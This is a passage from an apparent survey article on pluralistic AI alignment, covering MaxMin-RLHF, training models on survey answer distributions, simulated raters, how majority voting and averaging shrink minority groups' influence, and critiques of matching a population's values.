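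The language model then trains on the objective

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{u}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average score and adjusts the model in that group's favour, with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. The group's size has no effect. Suppose one reply scores 10 with the majority and 4 with a minority, while another scores 5 with both. The rule picks the second, so each member of the majority loses 5 points and each member of the minority gains 1.

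These scores are also hard to compare between groups. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 5 to all of a group's scores doesn't change the choices it predicts for that group. But it could change which group the algorithm treats as worst off.

The first experiment used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to write film reviews. In the feedback, 80% favoured positive reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Training with a single reward produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. But the majority was indifferent to length and the minority to tone, so the same review could satisfy both, which a single answer cannot do for groups that disagree about abortion or military service.

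The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters. GPT-4 simulated the raters, with instructions to prefer one style of answer or another. After four rounds, every simulated rater had been sorted into the right group. A single reward model predicted the choices of two equally large groups with 67% and 70% accuracy. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is below the 50% expected from guessing.

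GPT-4 then judged the tuned models' answers to 50 prompts against those of the original Tulu2-7B. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each tuned model won by each group's standards, for three pairs of groups. In the ten-to-one row, the second group is the minority.

| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward, equal groups | 56.0 / 52.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 55.9 / 52.6 |
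| Single reward, ten to one | 55.1 / 45.1 | 54.0 / 46.0 | 56.0 / 45.0 |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5 / 60.0 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 57.8 / 55.6 |

The minority does 10 to 15 points better under MaxMin-RLHF than under the lopsided single reward. But MaxMin-RLHF seems to have learned its rewards from equal numbers of raters in each group, so the row with equal groups is the fairer comparison. MaxMin-RLHF still wins all six comparisons there, but by three points on average. With 50 prompts, a single win rate has a standard error of about seven points.

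Later work supports the existence of the problem more clearly than it supports the proposed solution. In *No Preference Left Behind*, Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) found the same neglect of minorities in direct preference optimisation, which has no separate reward model. As training went on, the model increasingly favoured replies that expressed the most common opinion. For the least common opinion, it ranked the preferred reply below the rejected one from the start, and the gap widened.

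### Training on how often people give each answer

Chosen and rejected replies are an indirect record of what a population thinks. Surveys give the shares directly, and a model can train on those. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, did this with the World Values Survey. A prompt gives a country, a question and its answer options, and training adjusts the probabilities that the model assigns to the answer letters so as to reduce

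$$\text{Loss} = \sum_{i} P_{\text{human}}(o_i \mid Q)\,\log \frac{P_{\text{human}}(o_i \mid Q)}{P_{\text{model}}(o_i \mid Q)}.$$

This is the KL divergence from the country's real answer shares to the model's, and it is zero when they match. If a country splits 60/40 on a question, the model therefore learns to answer 60/40, and the minority's answer is part of the target instead of noise.

Cao and colleagues trained seven models on 150 questions from 46 countries. They tested the models on African and middle-income countries absent from the training data, and on later questions in the survey the models had not seen. As a check, they also ran the tests with a randomly chosen wrong country in the prompt. The scores below are for the tuned Llama 3 with eight billion parameters. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

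| | African countries, familiar questions | Familiar countries, new questions | African countries, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.650 | 0.585 | 0.589 |
| After training, wrong country in prompt | 0.826 | 0.756 | 0.751 |
| After training, right country in prompt | 0.881 | 0.777 | 0.783 |

Training helped in every case, and more with new countries than with new questions. But on average across all tests, 82% of the gain remained when the prompt gave the wrong country. So the model mostly learned how people's answers tend to spread in general, and only a little about how countries differ. This fits the paper's finding that all the models' answers varied less between countries than real people's do.

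Part of the gain also just recovers what the Llama model had lost in earlier tuning. Before any survey training, the untuned version averaged 0.765 and the tuned version 0.613. Afterwards they were almost level, at 0.812 for the untuned version and 0.823 for the tuned one. The comparison also somewhat overstates the benefit of survey training, because the models without it gave their answers through letter probabilities, the method that did worst in Meister's tests. Asking them to state percentages would have been a harder baseline to beat.

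The improvement did carry over to a different survey. On Pew's questions about global attitudes, the tuned Llama model rose from 0.617 to 0.767 for ten countries in the training data, and picked the most common answer 56% of the time, up from 47%. Cao and colleagues still advise against using any of these models in place of a survey. The trained models also only fill in multiple-choice answers, which is very different from writing to people as an assistant does.

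Yao's team tried to close that distance with group distributional preference optimisation. The model first picks a stance, which the researchers call a belief, and then writes a reply that argues for it. If $b$ is the belief, the probability of a reply is

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{b} p(y \mid b, x)\, p(b \mid x).$$

Training has a separate term for each factor. One is again a KL divergence, which brings the frequencies of the beliefs close to the group's real frequencies $p^*(b \mid x)$. (It comes with a smaller term that teaches the model to write the belief out in words.) The other is the loss from direct preference optimisation, applied after the belief is fixed. Let $h(y)$ be the logarithm of the ratio between a reply's probability now and its probability in the starting model, given the same question and belief. The loss is then

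$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_c) - h(y_r)\,]\big),$$

where $y_c$ is a reply that argues for the belief, $y_r$ is one that argues for another, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the difference counts. Ordinary preference data contain "A is better than B" from some people and "B is better than A" from others, and these cancel out. Once each comparison comes with a belief, they no longer contradict each other. On the streets question, the model would pick broad expansion, exemptions or no change in 50%, 30% and 20% of runs, then argue for whichever it had picked.

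For data, the researchers used opinion polls from the United States, Pakistan and South Africa, and had GPT-3.5 turn the questions into short dialogues with a reply for each answer. These are the average Jensen–Shannon distances from the polls for Pythia, a model with 2.8 billion parameters:

| Country | Ordinary training on the preferred replies | Direct preference optimisation | With beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
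| United States | 0.122 | 0.352 | 0.068 |
| Pakistan | 0.126 | 0.328 | 0.083 |
| South Africa | 0.137 | 0.386 | 0.087 |

Direct preference optimisation moved the model much further from public opinion than plain imitation of the preferred replies did, and the new method brought it closer. The new method also came closest of the three on real Amazon film reviews, where the star rating stood for the belief.

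These distances measure the beliefs the model picks, not the text a user reads. GPT-4o judged that only 57% to 59% of Pythia's replies expressed the belief the model had just picked. The other methods did worse, but if failures are more common for some beliefs than for others, the opinions in the replies could be distributed quite differently from those in the poll. GPT-3.5 also wrote many versions of each question (18,000 dialogues from 469 American questions in the smaller dataset), so some of the test may reword questions the model saw in training.

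### Does the training carry over?

Polls cover few of the questions people ask an assistant, so training on them is useful only if it improves answers to other questions. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, tested this on 1,506 American opinion questions using a very small model, the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. The training loss was cross-entropy, which has the same minimum as the KL divergence. Jo measured errors by Wasserstein distance, which accounts for the order of the answers, so mistaking "a top priority" for "important" counts as a smaller error than mistaking it for "should not be done".

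Training reduced the average distance from 0.22 to 0.12 on the training questions and to 0.13 on new questions from the same source, so nearly all of the improvement carried over. Jo also tried a much simpler correction, which spread out all of the untrained model's answers by the same factor. This reduced the distance to 0.17, achieving over half of the improvement from training without teaching the model anything about any question.

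Jo then trained the model on one topic at a time, such as religion, politics or COVID-19, and tested it on seven others. Results improved for almost every pair of training and test topics. The largest gains were between related topics, for example from politics to trust in institutions, and from technology companies to the place of technology in everyday life. Jo compared these results with the uncorrected model, though, so some of the gain on less related topics may again come from spreading the answers out.

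Open-ended answers were harder. Jo used questions from *Family Feud*, a game show in which contestants guess what a hundred people said, such as things people read besides books. On new questions, the total variation distance fell by only 0.07, to 0.67. After training, none of the model's answers matched any of the hundred people's on a fifth of these questions, down from about 30% before training.

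Training also had unintended effects. After training on the opinion questions, the model did worse on a general-knowledge test in almost all the subjects shown. After training on the game-show questions, it did better on that test, but it broke off about a third of its short stories early and told jokes without the punchline, probably because it had learned to stop after a few words. Larger models may be less affected. Still, these side effects resemble the changes in sycophancy that Zhao's team found after training on group opinions. In both cases, a developer who checked only how well the model matched the survey would have missed them.

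### Simulated people as the training signal

Where no survey exists, a developer might train on the reactions of simulated people. In the clearest test of this idea, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained an AI system to share out money in a way that people would vote for. The test, reported in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, did not involve a language model.

Four people played an investment game for ten rounds. In each round, one player received ten coins and the other three received the same smaller number, or ten as well. Everyone chose how much to put into a common fund, which grew by 60%, and a rule then divided the fund among the players. The researchers had about 4,000 records from pilot games, and trained small neural networks to imitate how much people contributed. The pilots also showed what best predicted a vote, namely how much a rule had paid a player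 relative to the coins that player started with. If $\rho_A$ and $\rho_B$ are a player's total relative payouts under two rules, each simulated player voted for rule A with probability

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-1.4(\rho_A-\rho_B)}}.$$

The system then adjusted its rule 10,000 times to win more of these votes, running over a thousand simulated games each time. That is about ten million games, far more than anyone could run with people. The resulting rule paid players roughly in proportion to the fraction of their coins they had contributed, and paid almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half of their coins.

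Real players then tried this rule and a rival, and voted for the one they preferred. The AI's rule won 66% of votes against equal division and 61% against returning each player's own contribution plus its growth. Against the strongest rival, which paid players strictly by the fraction of their starting coins they contributed, it won 54.5% overall but only 47% when starting coins were most unequal. It also won 62% against people who had practised the task for an hour and earned money for each vote.

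A second system shows what the human data contributed. The researchers trained it in the same way, but with simulated players who only maximised their own earnings. It learned to pay mainly the three poorer players. When real people played under this rule, the richest player soon stopped contributing and everyone lost out, so the rule based on human data won 57% of the votes. When all players started with equal coins, the two rules did equally well. *Deep mechanism design*, a later review, explains that unequal starts create the harder problem, because a rule that gives too much of the rich player's contribution to the others removes that player's reason to contribute.

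The simulated voters let the system explore rules that nobody had played, and they carried over one important fact about people from the pilot data. They could not add any concern missing from that data. Each simulated player's vote depended only on its own relative payout, so it could not reflect unfairness to somebody else. Koster and colleagues also warn that maximising votes can favour a majority at a minority's expense. This was less of a problem in their game than it might be elsewhere, because the poorer players were the majority.

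Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Socially Aligned Language Models in Simulated Human Society*, applied a similar idea to text, using much less human data. They built three societies of 100 simulated people, with a different OpenAI model running each society, and gave them 9,662 contentious questions from Anthropic's preference data. One simulated person drafted an answer, its neighbours rated it and explained their ratings, and the drafter revised it. ChatGPT also rated the answers as an outside observer. This produced 169,000 training examples, including criticisms and revisions that ordinary preference data lack.

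The researchers used them to train Alpaca, a model with seven billion parameters. For each question, the loss compares the highest-rated reply with the others:

$$J = J_{\text{best}} + \lambda \sum_{i \ne \text{best}} \max\big\{J_{\text{best}} - J_i + (r_{\text{best}} - r_i)\,M,\; 0\big\}.$$

$J_i$ is low when the model assigns reply $i$ a high probability, $r_i$ is the reply's rating, and $M$ sets how much ratings count. The model learns to produce the best reply and to make each of the others less probable than it, by a margin that grows with the difference in rating. Training took about ten hours on eight processors. Liu and colleagues report that the model beat other methods on six tests of socially acceptable behaviour and was harder to trick.

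The design has the same weakness as a single reward for representing many groups, because it combines the neighbours' ratings into one score and training makes every reply except the highest-rated one less likely. The simulated society could add more feedback and detailed criticism, but it can't show how any real population divides, because its members aren't matched to one. Whatever they agree on comes from the OpenAI models that play them.

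Simulated judges can also overrate models trained on their ratings. *SOTOPIA-π (2024)* describes a model trained on social interactions that another model had rated highly, and reports that such ratings overestimated the abilities of models trained this way. Koster's study avoided this problem by putting the final decision to a vote of new human players.

### Training compared with consulting

Training takes more computing at the start and less afterwards. Liu's ten hours of computing are needed only once, while Modular Pluralism's large model needs six passes for every multiple-choice question, and SAGE would need about ten simulated replies before it could begin to write. For an assistant that answers millions of people, training is likely to take far less computing overall. But only someone with access to a model's parameters can train it freely, so outsiders may find it easier to put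 advisers around a commercial model. Training also has to be repeated when opinions change, because a model that learned from the 2017–2022 World Values Survey will keep giving those answers until somebody retrains it.

Consulting makes it easier to see where an answer came from. A system can show the user the comments or simulated replies it used, even if the large model adds sentences of its own. Once training has mixed several groups into the same parameters, nobody can tell from an answer how much each group counted. Yao's method is a partial exception because it writes a belief before each reply, so a user can see which stance the reply takes. But Yao and colleagues let developers set the target frequencies themselves for fairness, and a user couldn't tell such a target from a poll result. A developer who consults a pool of models can publish the weight given to each one and change it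 without retraining.

A pool of small models is also easier to extend to a missing group, because someone can train another model and add it. In MaxMin-RLHF, a new group needs raters, a reward model and another round of training for the language model. If the developer sets too few groups, the method merges a small group with a larger one that it only partly resembles. Cao's models can answer for a country that was absent from training if the prompt names it, but for African countries the right name improved the score on familiar questions by only 0.055 over a wrong one.

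The two approaches can also complement each other. Jo objects that Modular Pluralism assumes its community models represent their communities, which is hard to check when they have learned from news and forum posts. Yao's method matches a group's measured opinions but needs a separate model for each group. If Modular Pluralism used models trained with Yao's method, each could be checked against survey data from its group, and a developer could still add a group without retraining the rest.

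## How aggregation can enlarge demographic imbalance

Systems that train on people's preferences and systems that consult simulated people both start from some record of what people think, and some groups are underrepresented in that record. A system can preserve, correct or worsen this imbalance, and critics of aggregation argue that common methods worsen it.

### Passing on an imbalance and enlarging it

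Let $p$ be a group's share of the population, $q$ its share of the input (such as ratings), and $s$ its share of influence on the output. If $q$ is no larger than $p$, the system amplifies the imbalance when

$$p - s > p - q, \qquad \text{or more simply} \qquad s < q.$$

A group that makes up 20% of the population but provides 12% of the ratings is underrepresented by 8 percentage points. Aggregation preserves that gap if the group ends up with 12% of the influence, and doubles it to 16 points if the group ends up with 4%.

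One way to measure a group's influence is to count how often the model gives the group's answer on questions where the group disagrees with everyone else. Suppose 60% of people hold one view, 40% hold another, and each side supplies ratings in proportion to its size. A model that answers in proportion to the ratings gives the minority's answer 40% of the time, while a model that follows the majority vote never gives it. Since the ratings matched the population, the whole 40-point shortfall comes from the voting rule.

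Majority voting can make the same people lose every time. Suppose a model gives the majority's answer to a hundred questions that each split 60/40. If different people are in the minority each time, everybody gets the answer they prefer about 60 times. If the same 40% are always in the minority, they never get the answer they prefer, while everyone else always does. The average is 60 in both cases, so it doesn't show the difference.

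Following the majority can also widen the gap between groups when they are less uniform, as real groups are. Suppose a fifth of the population belongs to a group in which 70% favour a stricter rule, compared with 32.5% of everyone else, so that 40% of the whole population favours it. If the model gives each answer as often as the population does, its answer matches a group member's view 46% of the time and anyone else's 53.5% of the time. If it always gives the majority answer, those rates become 30% and 67.5%, and the gap grows from 7.5 percentage points to 37.5.

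Training can have a similar effect without a vote. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) warns that later optimisation may amplify biases that a reward model has learned from preference data. In the earlier example about caring for a parent, strong optimisation made the model choose an option with 58% support in 96% of its answers.

A plain weighted average of answers does not amplify an imbalance, because a 60/40 split stays 60/40. Critics of systems that use one therefore object to the steps around the average. Some groups supply less text and fewer ratings, a vote or an optimiser favours the larger side, the model portrays smaller groups less accurately, and some people belong to no listed group.

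### Who supplies the text and ratings

The best-known evidence of a skew dates from 2023. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put 1,498 questions from American opinion surveys to nine models and compared the answers with those of 60 American groups. Their test, OpinionQA, gives a score of 1 for a perfect match and takes account of the order of the answer options. These are some of the scores for two OpenAI models, one before tuning on human feedback became standard and one after:

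| Group | davinci (untuned) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income below $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 |

The tuned model matched all four groups less well than the untuned one, and the drop was larger for poor and very conservative people. The untuned model was closer to the poor than to the rich, but tuning reversed this.

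The raters are a plausible cause. OpenAI described an earlier model's raters as mostly young, Southeast Asian or White, and university-educated, with almost nobody over 65. The groups that all nine models matched poorly included people over 65, widowed people and those who often attend religious services. But OpenAI did not publish who rated answers for the models in the test, so this pattern does not establish the cause.

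text-davinci-003 also typically gave one option a probability above 99%, and its answers resembled the most common views of liberals and moderates. That looks like amplification on top of the skew, since liberals who disagree with most other liberals disappear as well. The researchers read these figures from the probabilities of the answer letters, though, a method that tends to exaggerate how one-sided a tuned model is.

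Newer measurements suggest that some skew remains, though its pattern has changed. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) gives alignment scores for five later models. Claude 3.5 scored almost the same for Americans under 30 (92.5) as for those over 65 (92.1), while the much smaller OLMo 2 scored 68.9 and 62.1. Claude's scores differed more by education, with 93.7 for people with some college education and 88.8 for those who had not finished high school. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) found that models matched opinion in the United States, Canada and Chile better than in Myanmar or Egypt. Prompting a model in a country's own language improved the match in over 82% of cases.

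Even a diverse pool of raters can produce unbalanced data. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) points out that crowdsourcing projects often don't limit how many items one person may rate, so a dataset may mostly reflect its most active raters.

### What a vote does with disagreement

Developers often collect several ratings of each item and keep the majority's label. Suppose a group supplies a share $q$ of the raters, and all its members find a certain kind of reply offensive while nobody else does. With three randomly chosen raters per reply, the label is "offensive" with probability

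$$3q^2(1-q) + q^3.$$

With three raters per item, a group with 12% of the raters gets its label 4% of the time, and a group with 20% gets its label 10% of the time. With five raters, the second figure falls to 6%. Adding raters makes the majority vote a better guide to what most raters think, but it gives the minority less influence. With 123 raters per item, even a group with 40% of them would get its label only about 1% of the time.

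*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) used a dataset of 350 conversations between people and a chatbot, each rated by 123 people. It derived simple rules that predict which replies each demographic group considers unsafe. Most groups had rules of their own that flagged replies the majority had labelled safe. A model trained on the majority's labels would not learn that these groups objected.

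*On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) measured how often individual raters of different races, genders and political views agreed with the combined label. According to *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, combined labels agree disproportionately with white raters. A review, *The Consensus Trap* (2026), concludes that majority voting typically defaults to a Western, White and male perspective. The chatbot data only partly support that conclusion. White people, women, graduates and the youngest generation were each the largest group in their category, and their rules added least to the majority's. So the vote seems to favour the largest group of raters in each category, which is not always men in the case of gender.

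Averaging people's preferences before making a choice can also shrink a minority's influence. For example, *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) used 18 million choices by 1.3 million people on Moral Machine, a website where people judged whom a driverless car with failed brakes should spare. The system represents each voter by a list of numbers (a vector) for how much each feature of an outcome counts, averages the vectors, and picks the outcome that scores highest under the averaged vector.

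Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analysed this rule for two groups whose members all think alike. Let the minority have a share $\alpha$ of the population, and let $\varphi$ be the angle between the two groups' vectors. If everyone is truthful, the angle $\psi$ between the average and the majority's vector satisfies

$$\tan\psi = \frac{\alpha\sin\varphi}{1-\alpha+\alpha\cos\varphi}.$$

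The groups disagree on a fraction $\varphi/180°$ of dilemmas, and the minority wins a fraction $\psi/\varphi$ of those.

| Dilemmas on which the groups disagree | Disputes won by a 40% minority | Disputes won by a 20% minority |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 39% | 18% |
| 67% | 34% | 12% |
| 83% | 26% | 6% |
| 94% | 11% | 2% |

The minority always wins less than its share, and the shortfall grows as the groups move apart. Two nearly opposite vectors mostly cancel out, and the larger group determines the direction of what remains. Sampling from the average of the groups' answers to each dilemma would give the minority its full 40% or 20%.

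Voters can also exaggerate their preferences. Feffer and colleagues prove that whatever the minority reports, the majority can report a vector that makes the average equal its true preferences. In any stable outcome, where neither side would gain by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute. No stable outcome exists if the groups are close in size and almost completely opposed. People who rate chatbot replies rarely know enough about the rule or the other raters to do this, so the result for truthful voters is more relevant to language models.

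Feffer and colleagues considered two alternatives. Taking the median of each number in the vectors removes the incentive to exaggerate, but the majority then always wins, even when everyone is truthful. Using the preferences of one randomly chosen person gives each group its proportional share over many decisions, but economists have called this unattractive because it leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone else's preferences.

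### A study of 1,095 raters

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied both the raters and the rule for combining their ratings. The researchers recruited 1,095 people, nearly all from the United States and Germany. Each person rated five replies that a model without safety training had written to prompts about gender. Participants scored each reply for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, giving 27,375 ratings in total. The researchers aimed for a balanced sample but ended up with 587 liberals and 208 conservatives, 748 White and 138 Black participants, and only 46 people over 60.

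People who rated the same reply disagreed in 85% of cases. Some of the disagreement followed demographic lines:

| Raters | Compared with | What they rated | Odds of a higher rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | Toxicity | 18% lower |
| Men | Women | Stereotypical bias | 21% lower |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Sensitivity | 28% higher |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Emotional awareness | 27% higher |
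| Black | White | Sensitivity | 58% higher |
| Black | White | Emotional awareness | 44% higher |
| Aged 51–60 | Aged 18–30 | Helpfulness | 41% lower |

These are differences in odds, and the corresponding differences in percentages are smaller. If 50% of women agreed that a reply was toxic, about 45% of otherwise similar men would. Raters in the same group also disagreed a great deal, so a person's group is a fairly weak predictor of their ratings. Americans and Germans did not differ significantly on any of the five dimensions.

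Ali and colleagues then trained seven models, with one to 14 billion parameters, on different groups' ratings. GPT-4o-mini scored the results from 0 to 1. Training on women's ratings gave toxicity scores 0.035 lower than training on men's. Emotional awareness scores were 0.049 higher after training on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and 0.046 higher after training on White raters' ratings than on Black raters'.

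These differences show that the choice of raters changes the model, but not that one group's feedback is better, because the standard for comparison came from GPT-4o-mini. Black raters had found the original replies more emotionally aware than White raters did, and might also prefer the model trained on their ratings, but the researchers didn't ask them. The researchers also used equal numbers of ratings from the groups they compared, so the experiment didn't measure how training affects an imbalance between groups.

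The study's best-known result comes from another experiment, which compared five ways of handling several ratings of the same reply:

| Method | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Take the majority's rating | −0.158 |
| Keep one person's rating | −0.146 |
| Use only replies with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that majority voting suppresses minority perspectives, but this experiment measured only toxicity, and a model can become less toxic while representing some groups worse. They did not report how much each group influenced any of the five versions.

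The methods also used different amounts of data. Keeping every rating gave 5,475 ratings, while averaging or voting left one label for each of 1,761 replies, and only about 260 replies had unanimous ratings. With about three raters per reply and five possible ratings, there was often no majority, so the researchers broke ties at random. This may be why voting did hardly better than keeping one person's rating. Averaging did almost as well as keeping every rating, even though it also left one label per reply. Using information from all the raters seems to have helped most, whether or not the labels still showed their disagreement.

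A five-point scale reduced toxicity 22% more than a yes-or-no scale. Direct preference optimisation reduced it about eight times as much as a rival training method and improved emotional awareness more. These two comparisons also provide no evidence about imbalance.

### Groups the model knows badly or not at all

A group with the right weight still loses influence if the model gets its views wrong. For example, simulated Reddit users sided with posters whom the real users had blamed. Minorities inside a group also lose influence when the model ignores differences of opinion within the group.

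Smaller groups may suffer more from this. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) tested 17 models on 6,919 Reddit communities. Each model was given a description of a community and about four replies to a post, and had to pick the reply the community's members preferred. The best model was right 40% of the time, and accuracy was markedly lower for communities with fewer subscribers. Lin and Wei link this to the amount of data available about each community. Part of the drop could also come from their use of upvotes to estimate which reply members preferred, since upvotes may be less reliable where few people vote. Modular Pluralism's uneven gains across countries fit the same pattern.

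The errors compound at each step. The group with 20% of the population makes up only 12% of the raters. If simulated people replace the raters and give the group's real view only half the time, that view makes up 6% of the ratings. After a majority vote among three ratings, it determines about 1% of the labels.

Someone also has to choose which groups to represent. OpinionGPT, for example, covers only groups that have their own question-and-answer forum on Reddit. When Williams and colleagues tested the system, they had to take their definition of "old people" from the forum of that name. Survey forms can also leave people out. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) warns that broad categories may erase the experiences of more specific groups.

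### What the remedies change

Suppose groups A, B and C make up 60%, 30% and 10% of a population but supply 70%, 25% and 5% of the ratings. The table shows each group's share of the output if the system answers in proportion to its weights.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings as collected | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| Stratified sampling | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Equal group weights | 33% | 33% | 33% |
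| Equal weights, but no model of C | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| The same after adding a model of C | 33% | 33% | 33% |

**Stratified sampling** recruits people from each group in proportion to its size, which moves 10 points of influence from A to B and C. It is the most direct remedy for a skewed pool, but it doesn't change the aggregation rule. Under majority vote, A still wins every time, even if B and C both disagree with it. Some groups are also hard to recruit. If a quarter of the population were over 60, each of the 46 people over 60 in Ali's study would have to count about six times to make up for those missing, and a few unusual people could then distort the result.

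**Equal group weights** give C more than three times its share of the population, and each member of C counts six times as much as a member of A. If B and C agree, they outweigh A by two to one, even though A is the majority. Equal weights slightly improved accuracy in *Demographic Pluralism*, but that does not make them fair.

**Protecting the worst-off group** gives more influence to whichever group the model currently serves worst, regardless of size. If that is group C, 10% of the population can determine the direction of training while the model becomes worse for the other 90%. The second-worst-off group gets no help until it becomes the worst-off. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) acknowledges that such training can protect minorities, but criticizes it for relying on stable, coherent groups, because people's preferences change and their group membership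 can be unclear.

**Adding a model for a missing community** helps that community if the model describes it accurately. In the table, C's share rises from zero to a third, while A's and B's shares fall. In Modular Pluralism's pool of six, a seventh model would get 14% of the weight whether its community made up half the population or a thousandth of it.

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* suggests keeping the majority's safety rules and adding those of underrepresented groups. Because a rule can only mark a reply as unsafe, each added group gets a veto. In one of the conversations, a chatbot suggested tea for a cough, which graduates labelled unsafe and people without a college education labelled safe. A rule like the graduates' would block the reply for everyone, and people without a college education could not add a rule to restore it. Wu and Bodhwani ask developers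 to report who sets such safety limits and whether those limits suppress some populations more than others.

All of these remedies require a list of groups. Two methods that do not are keeping the full spread of ratings and drawing one person's answer at random. Both would keep aggregation from enlarging an imbalance, but they would not correct one already present in the pool of raters.

### People who belong to several groups

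Groups are hardest to list when identities intersect. A sample of 50 men and 50 women, of whom 50 are Black and 50 are White, is balanced by gender and by race. But if all the Black participants are men, the sample contains no Black women, and checking gender and race separately would not reveal this.

Protecting the worst-off group can fail in the same way. Suppose White people make up 80% of a population and Black people 20%, with equal numbers of men and women in each group. A model scores 8 with White men, White women and Black men, but 2 with Black women. If the list of groups contains only men, women, Black people and White people, Black people are the worst-off group, with an average score of 5. The developer can raise that average to 6 by increasing Black men's score from 8 to 10, while Black women's score stays at 2.

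There are soon too many combinations of demographic categories to list them all. The categories in Ali's study (five age bands, three genders, two countries, seven ethnicities and five political positions) produce 1,050 combinations, nearly as many as its 1,095 participants. If politics, ethnicity and gender were unrelated in the sample, it would contain about 13 Black conservative women.

A statistical model can estimate ratings for people with a particular combination of attributes by assuming that the effects of each attribute combine in a simple way. Ali's analysis makes this assumption and estimates that being both Black and conservative raises the odds of a higher emotional-awareness rating by 83%. The study did not test whether this holds for Black conservatives, who might resemble other Black participants, other conservatives or neither. *Demographic Pluralism* makes a similar simplifying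 assumption when it multiplies population shares.

More detailed questions about raters would help, but the answers would also make individuals easier to identify. *When the Majority is Wrong* advises against predicting a group's views as a substitute for recruiting its members. It recommends using such predictions to find cases where a developer should collect more ratings from a community or leave the decision to its members.

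## Whether matching a population's values is the right target

Some critics would object to matching a population's values even if a developer solved every problem described so far and the model matched its reference population exactly. The simulated people would answer as the real ones would, every group would have its proper weight, and no step between the survey and the final answer would reduce anyone's share. But the goal of matching a population is a normative specification, a statement of what the model ought to say or value, and these critics think it rests on an idealised picture of people and of good answers.

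### What the methods may idealise

The charge has three versions, and a reply to one may leave the others untouched.

To match people's values, a developer has to treat those values as stable enough to measure and consistent enough to put into a target. Developers often also infer them from a demographic label such as "woman over sixty". Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought*, describe current simulation as "demographics in, behavior out" and argue that simulated people need reasoning that researchers can trace.

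Another version is about what a model should tell someone who asks for advice. Neither a survey nor an Overton window shows this, however accurate the survey is.

Another worry is that simulated people are kinder, fairer or more rational than the people they replace. One measured error of this kind, described earlier, was that simulated Reddit users excused posters whom the real users had blamed. Some developers might prefer the better-behaved version.

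### The argument for aggregation

The case for the methods in this field is rarely set out in full, but it seems to need three premises:

1. The people whom a model's answers affect should have those answers represent them.
2. Developers can capture these people's values in a target.
3. Answers that meet the target are legitimate, meaning that even people who disagree with them have reason to accept them.

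The widely accepted idea that those affected deserve representation is weak support for matching a whole population's values, because some people are affected more than others. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a model that can write copyrighted short stories. Most would say yes, but the much smaller group of writers has far more at stake, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider giving copyright holders a veto. For judgments about harm, they suggest choosing raters from the people the harm would affect most directly. Both approaches give some people more weight than others, whereas a survey of the whole population weights everyone equally.

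Sometimes no survey covers the people with a stake in an AI's answer. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, describe a hospital official who wants a quick briefing for the board about a suspected data leak by a contractor. The assistant's answer matters to the patients, the board, the compliance officers and the contractor, but no census would group them as a population.

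A theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955 gives the best-known mathematical argument for aggregation. Suppose that every person's preferences, and the AI system's, obey the standard axioms of rational choice under uncertainty, and that everybody has the same beliefs about the facts. Suppose also that the system prefers one outcome to another whenever every person does. Then the system must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of people's utilities:

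$$U(x) = w_1U_1(x) + w_2U_2(x) + \dots + w_nU_n(x).$$

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights, reasoning that people who did not know which person they would become should treat each possibility as equally likely.

Even if we accept all this, the theorem doesn't support a model that answers in proportion to opinion. If plan A gives 60 people one point each and plan B gives 40 people one point each, the equally weighted sum ranks A higher every time, not 60% of the time. The theorem supports a single best answer, which is closer to ordinary preference tuning than to distributional pluralism. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt its assumption that people's preferences obey the axioms.

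### Whether a target can capture people's values

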